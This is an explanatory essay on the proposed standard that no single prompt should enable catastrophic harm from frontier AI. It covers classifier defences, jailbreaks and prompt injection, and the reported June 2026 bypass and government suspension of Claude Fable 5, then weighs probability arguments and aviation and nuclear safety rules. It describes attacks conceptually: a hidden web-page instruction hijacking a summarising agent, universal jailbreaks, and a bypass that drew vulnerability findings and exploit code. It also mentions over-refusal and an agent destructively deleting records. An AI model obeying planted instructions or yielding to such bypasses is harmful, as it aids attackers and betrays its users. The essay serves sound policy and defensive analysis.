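# Should a Single Bad Prompt Ever Be Enough to Cause a Catastrophe? The Robustness Standard for Frontier AI

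## What "one bad prompt" means and how models are defended

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out computer tasks for users. The knowledge that makes them useful to a chemist or a security engineer could also help someone build a weapon or shut down a power grid. Their developers therefore train them to refuse harmful requests, and add filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access. Under the proposed robustness standard, these safeguards should be good enough that no single prompt, whether a user types it or a third party plants it in something the system reads, can cause catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties, the crippling of critical infrastructure, or harm on that scale. The proposal gained practical importance in June 2026, when a reported way around the safeguards of Anthropic's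 Claude Fable 5 led to the model's suspension.

Whether the standard is reasonable depends a lot on what counts as one prompt and what has to withstand it.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for help purifying a restricted chemical. Before reaching the model, the request passes through an input filter. This is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads inputs, outputs or a model's internal signals and blocks what looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic built such filters. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated example requests and answers for each topic, and the team trained the classifiers to distinguish permitted examples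 from restricted ones. If a new danger emerges, the team can edit the list and retrain the classifiers. However, because an input filter checks only the question, it can miss a request whose purpose becomes clear only once the answer starts to appear.

If a request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. Developers reward the model for giving helpful answers and for declining harmful requests, and many also train it on attempts to trick it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of the evidence, rates training on such attempts as effective but notes that users can still sometimes get a harmful answer just by rephrasing a request. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, using jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not seen in training, the model refused 14% of attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. Those figures date from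 January 2025 and describe one set-up, so they are a rough guide at best to current models.

If the model begins to answer, an output filter checks the text as it is generated. Sharma and colleagues' filter rescores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts it off when the score crosses a threshold. It judges what the user would actually receive, but it can miss an answer that looks harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem with a classifier that reads the question and answer together.

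Running a capable classifier over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the same team added a lightweight screen that checks all traffic first. It passes anything suspicious, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a stronger classifier that decides whether to refuse. The screen can tolerate many false alarms because it never refuses anyone itself. In the final design, the screen is a "probe", a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer. Filters can also fail because of software errors. During the tests by Sharma and colleagues, one such error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

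Prompts that get past these defenses still leave a record. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and act on jailbreaks. This policy has real drawbacks with those customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Staff or automated tools can search such records for patterns of misuse and close the accounts behind them. This can disrupt a project that needs weeks of questions, but it cannot take back an answer already given, and a ban does little if the same person can open another account under another name.

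These defenses depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its refusal training, with no filter or account review to stop them.

### Three situations, two of them with an adversary

The phrase "one bad prompt" covers at least three situations. In the most discussed one, a malicious user wants dangerous help that the developer means to withhold. A prompt that gets past the model's safeguards to obtain it is called a jailbreak. The user is the adversary in this case, and can reword the request, retry, and share techniques with others until something works.

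In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for an honest user. The danger is greatest for agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf by sending messages, running programs or changing files. For example, the owner of a web page might add a hidden line telling any AI system to finish with a pancake recipe. If an agent asked to summarise the page includes the recipe, the injection has worked. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in December 2025 why the problem is hard to fix. Developers try to mark some text as instructions and other text as data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between them. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using privileges that the outsider lacks.

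In the third situation, an agent carries out a careless instruction destructively, with no adversary involved. For example, an agent told to free up space on a server might delete the only copy of the company's records. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. The draft extends this to settings where nobody is attacking, because current models are unpredictable enough to warrant it.

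An adversary changes which kind of robustness matters. Typical-case robustness is good behaviour on the inputs people ordinarily send, while worst-case robustness is good behaviour on every input an adversary can find. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) gives the example of a fruit-recognition program that may call an orange a banana if a few pixels in the picture are changed. Such a program could label almost every ordinary photograph correctly and still have poor worst-case robustness. A grocer sorting fruit would probably never notice, because those pixel changes rarely happen by chance. But someone who profits from the mistake will look for it, and may find within hours a failure too rare to show up in ordinary use.

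Careless instructions are therefore mostly a problem of typical-case reliability, though with enough users even rare accidents happen. Jailbreaks and injections are worst-case problems. The robustness standard covers all three situations because it does not mention intent, but most of the dispute is about jailbreaks.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how many forbidden requests they unlock. Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot to keep the recipes secret. A wording that gets it to reveal the scone recipe and nothing else is a narrow jailbreak, while one that works for nearly every recipe is universal. In AI safety, a universal jailbreak works for nearly all harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or cyber attacks.

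Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, allowing only those that look very clearly safe. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. Legitimate users experience this as over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. A minor jailbreak only unblocks requests within this margin, so someone can defeat a safeguard and still obtain nothing dangerous.

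Researchers agree more on the idea of a universal jailbreak than on the threshold for one. Sharma and colleagues require it to work reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and to produce highly detailed, specific answers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, sets the threshold in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five, and called it universal only if it got answers to all eight. An announcement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak can therefore mean different things depending on who makes it.

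The danger of a jailbreak depends on both its breadth and its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. A jailbreak that unlocks a thousand facts from a school textbook gives almost no uplift. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time, before any other tool could find it, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero for uplift, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

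### How many answers a catastrophe takes

"Single prompt" can mean one message and its answer, one conversation in which the user gets stuck and asks again, or one reusable template that a user combines with any number of separate requests. The standard requires very different things depending on which meaning is used.

A weapons project would probably require answers to many questions. Sharma and colleagues set out three conditions for a model to give a non-expert serious help. Its answers must be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check them. It must help with the vast majority of the distinct questions on which the person would otherwise get stuck. Its answers must also be detailed and specific where general knowledge would not be enough. A narrow jailbreak fails the second condition almost by definition, whereas a universal one can meet all three, so evaluators care most about reusable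 templates. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), speaking for a team at the UK AI Security Institute that tests leading developers' safeguards, says the team looks for a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, rather than a one-off toxic output.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* assumes that catastrophic biological misuse would take at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands. The post was written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and its main author disclaims expertise in biosecurity. In a footnote, the author acknowledges that a handful of very good answers (between one and thirty) might already be dangerous, but doubts this while recognising that it could matter a great deal. Software is a clearer exception. Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher rating when a single output is severe enough on its own, such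 as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. The count is even less clear for agents, because one instruction can start a long series of steps with no further input from the user.

If "single prompt" means one message and one answer, a chatbot might meet the standard in biology without being especially well defended, because one answer isn't enough to make a weapon. If it means a reusable template, the standard comes close to requiring that no universal jailbreak exist for the most dangerous domains, which is much harder to achieve or prove.

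### What has to withstand the prompt

The strict standard requires that no single prompt can lead to catastrophic harm. It could apply to the model alone or to the whole deployed system, including its filters, access rules and reviewers. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly sorts defences into those that screen the prompt, those that train or steer the model, and those that operate at the system level.

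If a prompt gets the model to start writing out a dangerous procedure and the output filter stops it after a sentence, the model has failed but the system has not. Redwood Research extends this idea to a service built around a model that skilled users can jailbreak. Customers have to prove who they are before they can ask advanced biology questions, several monitoring models check the traffic, human experts read the most suspicious queries, and the developer bans offenders and reports them to the police. Such a service may well give out a dangerous answer, but the design relies on the user losing access long before collecting enough answers to do anything with them. Anyone who applies the standard to the system must decide whether a breach occurs when the user receives a forbidden answer or only when a catastrophe becomes possible, and people who argue about "robustness" often do not say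 which they mean.

There are four views on what to require. The first is that no single prompt should be enough to cause a catastrophe, because a low failure rate is little comfort when one failure could kill very many people. The second is that no deployed system can fully meet that requirement. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave this view formal support in June 2026 by arguing that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The third is that developers should rely on several safeguards together, known as defence in depth. Anthropic states its aim for Fable 5 in those terms: to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the rest by monitoring. The fourth is that developers should limit what the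 system can do in the first place. Similarly, the NCSC, in remarks reported by The Record, advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain, and to manage it through careful design and perhaps by using the technology for fewer purposes.

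## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public, with stronger safeguards to restrict the hacking abilities that both versions share. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to cut off every user of both versions by Friday night. The controls lasted eighteen days, while Anthropic and the government argued over whether one working bypass is reason enough to withdraw a model.

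### From release to shutdown

The government and Anthropic were on bad terms before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a contract dispute over Anthropic's wish to bar the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Trust fell further over an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations in April. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about fifty more. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House claims that one recipient of Mythos had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and that officials first threatened export controls when they learned of this about two weeks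 before the shutdown.

Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Reports differ on how far the government endorsed the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials knew the date and did not object.

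Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company about the bypass. By Herrera and Nolan's account, the news reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did, and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the findings. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026) reports that the agency told the White House it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed.

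Anthropic and the government give different accounts of Friday. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to cooperate. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), that it never refused to fix anything. Officials interviewed for *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) recall that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the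 model. If so, both sides may be partly right, since Anthropic could have been willing to fix the flaw but unwilling to take the model offline in the meantime.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or, in the wording published by Bloomberg (2026), to any "foreign person" wherever located. The order also affected users inside the United States because, as the law firm Steptoe explains, the "deemed export" rule treats giving a foreign national access on American soil as an export to that person's home country. It therefore covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

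### What the bypass yielded

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic confirmed both results on 30 June, but argued that they gave attackers no added capability. It had run the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

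Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, provided a partial check after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, describes her as the only outside expert known to have seen it. According to her summary, quoted in the post, some of the flaws were already publicly catalogued, and Amazon's researchers had planted the others in code written for the test. She also said that turning the model's output into scripts took several manual steps. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Her account supports the view that the bypass yielded little, but it is based on reading Amazon's report, so the claim about weaker models still depends largely on Anthropic's word.

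Officials described something much more serious, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s much narrower account, relayed by Quartz (2026), Amazon's scientists found that the safeguards "could be partially bypassed". Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. On the public evidence, the narrower account is more credible, at least for Amazon's findings. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, but if the other companies brought separate findings, Moussouris's reading would not cover them.

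### The government's reasons

In his letter, the closest thing to an official statement of reasons, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Anthropic likewise complained that the letter lacked specifics, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Export law controls who receives a technology, so Lutnick could act without saying how robust Fable 5's safeguards should be.

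It is doubtful that the law gave him this power. The Commerce Department relied on a provision of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Other experts told Reuters that export rules do not control remote access, which is how customers use models like Fable 5. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a second motive for the order, a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear how the White House had learned of this. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only selected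 partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to get around. The suspension is therefore not a clear example of how the government treats a jailbreak.

Even so, the jailbreak alone gave officials a serious argument for acting fast. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. When researchers use a bypass to extract a few minor flaws, officials cannot know within a day whether a variation would extract something far worse. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the model's dangerous capabilities were imminent. The NSA's opinion supported that conclusion. Anthropic was better placed than anyone to judge how far the bypass reached, but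 it was also preparing to go public and had a great deal to lose from a recall. Finally, the government can reverse a mistaken suspension within weeks, but not a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

Some people outside the administration accepted at least part of this reasoning. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". thezvi, who considers the jailbreak claim baseless, still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. He argues that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline when there is good reason, and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency.

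But this kind of uncertainty shrinks as people investigate. It can justify a pause of some days while government testers try variations on the bypass and run the same tasks on weaker models, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a model offline once they have the answers. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, yet Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The suspension also harmed security. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which about 80 security executives and experts argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

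### What each side was asking for

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic objected that recalling every model after the discovery of one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The argument depends on the premise that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, determined testers could force the withdrawal of any new model. Anthropic wanted the response to a jailbreak to depend on how much it unlocks and whether it adds anything to what other tools provide. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and a basis in technical facts.

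The government's standard is less clear, because officials seem to have asked for two different things. According to Sacks, they told Anthropic to fix this particular jailbreak or withdraw the model. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody can bypass, which is the strict standard. Anthropic's warning applies most strongly to the second demand, since many security experts think no known technique can meet it. A duty to repair each known jailbreak is much easier to meet, because it doesn't require a developer to prevent new ones, although it would still be very disruptive if the model had to stay offline during each repair.

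The warning also depends on the same rule applying to everyone. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official said that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. By that account, the rule would not have halted the whole industry in June 2026, but it would have applied to other developers once their models reached Mythos's level.

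### The terms of the return

Mythos 5, the less protected version, came back first. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The department had assessed the risk of diversion and judged the safeguards appropriate. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for the time being. This sequence makes sense if the main concern was who could use the models, because the government could name the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5.

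The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block what Amazon had found. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8.

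Anthropic says that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only that technique. As Tom's Hardware points out, Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities, because the new filter acts on the request and doesn't change the model's abilities. A filter that fails just under 1% of the time would also be weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. Anthropic responds that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

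Since the June repair, the classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, in addition to those the classifiers' safety margin already blocked. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure for the increase. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out.

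Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and Lutnick did not repeat it in his public remarks. If accurate, it is an important endorsement, particularly of the old safeguards, which the government had just treated as inadequate.

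Alongside the new classifier, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work with them during the tests.
- When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before publication.
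- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the government obtained through the suspension. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions only a general commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Anthropic separately began drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

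Officials let Fable 5 return while Anthropic was still saying publicly that full robustness is probably impossible, so whatever they had demanded in mid-June, they did not hold out for a model that nobody can jailbreak. They accepted something closer to a graded standard, which allows some jailbreaks but limits their severity, cost or frequency, and they did not say where the limits lie. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

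## The case that no single prompt should be enough

According to press accounts, US officials asked Anthropic in June 2026 for guardrails that nobody can bypass, though they let Fable 5 return without them. The argument behind that demand is older than the dispute. AI safety researchers were already making it in 2023, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A frontier model can give someone decisive help towards a catastrophe.
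2. Many people can send inputs to the model.
3. Some of those people are hostile and will search for inputs that defeat its safeguards.
4. Nobody can undo the harm once it has happened.
5. So it is not enough for the model to behave safely on typical inputs.

A good record with ordinary users does not show that a model is safe, but the strict standard requires further argument.

### How well the premises hold

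The claim that models can give decisive help has the most support in biology. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the barriers to bioterrorism are already falling and expects AI to speed this up. The report quotes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which acknowledges that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) lists AI as one of several developments that make a lethal human-made pathogen more likely, alongside advances in biology, risky research, geopolitical tension and a weakened US public health system. A model could therefore contribute a great deal to a catastrophe without being its only cause.

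But a model's help may not be decisive. Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes work by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or manipulation of the climate. They could not rule it out, but all three routes required human action, and even then an actor "would need to overcome significant constraints". This is a better objection to the title of Stephen Witt's *New York Times* essay of October 2025, "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", than to the premise that a single prompt could cause a catastrophe. An epidemic that killed a million people would be a catastrophe even though humanity would be far from extinct. Still, the constraints matter at that scale too. If a would-be attacker mainly lacks equipment or laboratory practice,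 even excellent advice from a model is not decisive.

Commercial models are normally widely available, but developers choose how widely to release them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, argues that when many people have a tool that can be either very beneficial or catastrophic, one of them might be enough to cause significant devastation. Identity checks can reduce the number of customers who can prompt a model, but they do much less to prevent prompt injection, because the person who plants the instructions doesn't need an account.

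People search for ways past safeguards. Two days after Fable 5 was released, Amazon's chief executive was discussing a bypass of the model with White House officials. Most of the people searching are researchers, hobbyists or users annoyed by refusals, and presumably very few people want mass casualties and have the patience to pursue them. But those few don't need to find a bypass themselves, because a hobbyist may post a working template online for anyone to use.

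Whether the harm is irreversible depends on its type. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, or make a person forget an answer. After a cyber attack on a power grid, engineers can usually restore the power and repair the flaw, although people may have died in the meantime. The premise that the harm is irreversible is therefore strongest for biology and for attacks that kill, and weaker for attacks that do mainly financial damage.

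If all four premises hold, no single prompt should be enough to cause a catastrophe, because the inputs that matter are the ones someone deliberately chose. A small probability is less reassuring when the stakes are this high. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people amounts to an expected 1,000 deaths a year.

The premises support only a requirement that something reliably stop a hostile prompt from causing a catastrophe. They don't establish whether that protection has to come from the model or from the system around it.

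### What repeated attempts add up to

A simple calculation shows why a low failure rate may not be enough. Let p be the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, and N the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million and N at one million, this comes to about 63%. A hundred attempts at 1% each give about the same result, because when p is small the result depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N.

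| Attempts, each with a one-in-a-million chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

To keep the chance of any success below 1% over a million attempts, a developer would need to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about one in 100 million. Published failure rates are far higher. Sharma and colleagues measured a rate of roughly 5% with their classifiers, which would give an attacker about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries.

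These numbers are unreliable because real attackers learn from earlier attempts, so their attempts are not independent and p is not fixed. They notice which wordings got a partial answer, drop what failed and build on what nearly worked, which raises p as they go. Suppose the chance of success starts at one in ten million and attackers learn enough to double it after every 100,000 attempts. Over a million attempts, the chance of at least one success would be over 99.99%, compared with 9.5% without learning, even though the chance on any single attempt never rises above about one in 19,000.

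Sharing makes matters worse. In the formula, a success is a single event, but other people can reuse a jailbreak once someone has found it. After someone publishes a reusable template, p for that template may be close to one for everybody until the developer notices and blocks it.

In practice, other factors favour the defender. If a model refuses a certain kind of request for a systematic reason, a million minor variations may all fail, and the formula then overstates the danger. Developers also learn from attempts. If their repairs and account bans halved each attempt's chance of success after every 100,000 attempts in the example above, instead of letting it double, a million attempts would have only about a 2% chance of producing even one success. These rates are invented, but the outcome seems to depend less on the initial failure rate than on which side learns faster. And one success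 is usually not enough for a catastrophe, since a biological attack would probably take many useful answers.

### Failures that ordinary use does not reveal

The calculation treats failures as rare accidents scattered among the inputs. The more serious worry is that a system can be excellent on almost all inputs and still fail nearly every time against someone who knows its weaknesses. FAR.AI made this case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay's central example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. FAR.AI's researchers trained a second program purely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 97% of games against a superhuman version. Letting KataGo look further ahead helped only somewhat. A later version of the attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined ten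 million positions per move, though about 2,000 are enough to make it strongly superhuman.

Go should have been a favourable case for the defence, because Go programs are built to beat opponents and their designers were therefore aiming at robustness from the start. The essay uses the result as evidence against the common hope that robustness will arrive by itself as systems become more capable. It also cites evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On a standard image-recognition test, the best ordinary system was right 91% of the time, while a leading defence could guarantee a correct answer on only 77.8% of images, and only against very small alterations. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

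That was the position in March 2023, and Go programs and image classifiers are not chatbots. The evidence shows that capability does not guarantee robustness, but we can't infer from it how robust a frontier model is in 2026. The pattern also held for language models for some time afterwards. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Gleave (2024) still called resistance to jailbreaks "far from a solved problem".

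FAR.AI's own target was less demanding than this evidence might suggest. It considers robustness solved once nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. Smaller failures are acceptable, such as an attacker tricking an AI system into giving away 10% too much in every trade, or even diverting most of its resources for a while, provided that the damage is not permanent and the attacker eventually runs out of tricks. This is close to the strict standard applied to outcomes, and it is compatible with many jailbreaks.

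FAR.AI was not optimistic about meeting even this low bar. Its essay gave explicitly subjective probabilities: 20% that someone would solve the problem before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, 45% that the solution would come afterwards, and 35% that it would never come. The main reason for hope is the history of cryptography. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999. But the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when FAR.AI wrote. Robustness may follow the same path, with many defences broken before one holds. However, a cipher has a precise mathematical job, whereas a safeguard has to recognise dangerous help in ordinary language, and people disagree about what counts as dangerous.

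A defence can be useful well before it reaches that point. Most people who want to misuse a model cannot invent a new attack, so a safeguard that only experts can defeat will stop them until an expert publishes the method. Software security works in much the same way. Major operating systems almost certainly contain serious undiscovered flaws, but most attackers cannot find one. FAR.AI complained that attacks on machine-learning systems were often alarmingly easy by comparison.

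Even robust safeguards on a commercial model protect very little once an equally dangerous open-weight model is available. Redwood Research acknowledges that its own monitoring proposals have the same limit.

### Airliners, reactors and warheads

Engineers in other fields have worked for decades with rules similar to the strict standard. The closest is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for large aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can comply with it. Manufacturers must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and the failure must not be catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one that would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. That threshold is far below the mass casualties at issue in AI.

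A second requirement, which covers combinations of failures, is that every catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. An encyclopaedia entry on the guidance, *AC 25.1309-1*, gives the limit as less than one in a billion per flight hour. For a "major" failure, one that significantly reduces safety margins, the limit is one in 100,000 per flight hour, and minor failures are allowed to occur during the life of every aircraft.

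Aviation therefore has a graded standard with a strict rule at the top. The strict rule is useful because a calculated probability is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If an engineer badly underestimates how often a valve sticks, the ban on catastrophic single failures still protects passengers.

However, manufacturers can meet this rule without making any part perfect. They assume that each part will fail and design the rest of the aircraft to survive it, using backups, physical separation, warnings to the crew and limits on the damage a failure can do. Under the same rule, AI developers would assume that some prompt will jailbreak the model, and would have to show that the whole system still prevents a catastrophe. The precedent therefore supports applying the strict standard to whole systems, but gives little support to demanding a model that nobody can jailbreak.

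Two details of the aviation rules apply particularly well to AI. The FAA treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one prompt gets past both a model's refusal training and its output filter, an aviation engineer would count one failure, and the developer could take no credit for having two safeguards. The FAA has also tightened its rules on hidden faults. Under the older rules, which dated back to 1970, an aircraft could win approval even if an undetected failure could leave it one more failure away from disaster. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from any two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. An undiscovered jailbreak is a similar hidden fault, because the safeguard seems to work until it is needed.

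US reactor regulations apply the same idea without a probability. The general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal nuclear rules require important safety systems, such as emergency cooling, to keep working after a single failure. Several failures with one cause again count as a single failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate probability benchmark of no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

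Nuclear weapons have to meet a rule called one-point safety. A fire, a crash or a bullet might set off the conventional explosive in a warhead. If detonation starts at any one point in that explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Because the rule covers any point, designers have to account for the worst point as well as the most likely one. This makes the rule closer to worst-case robustness than the aviation limit, which is an average over flight hours.

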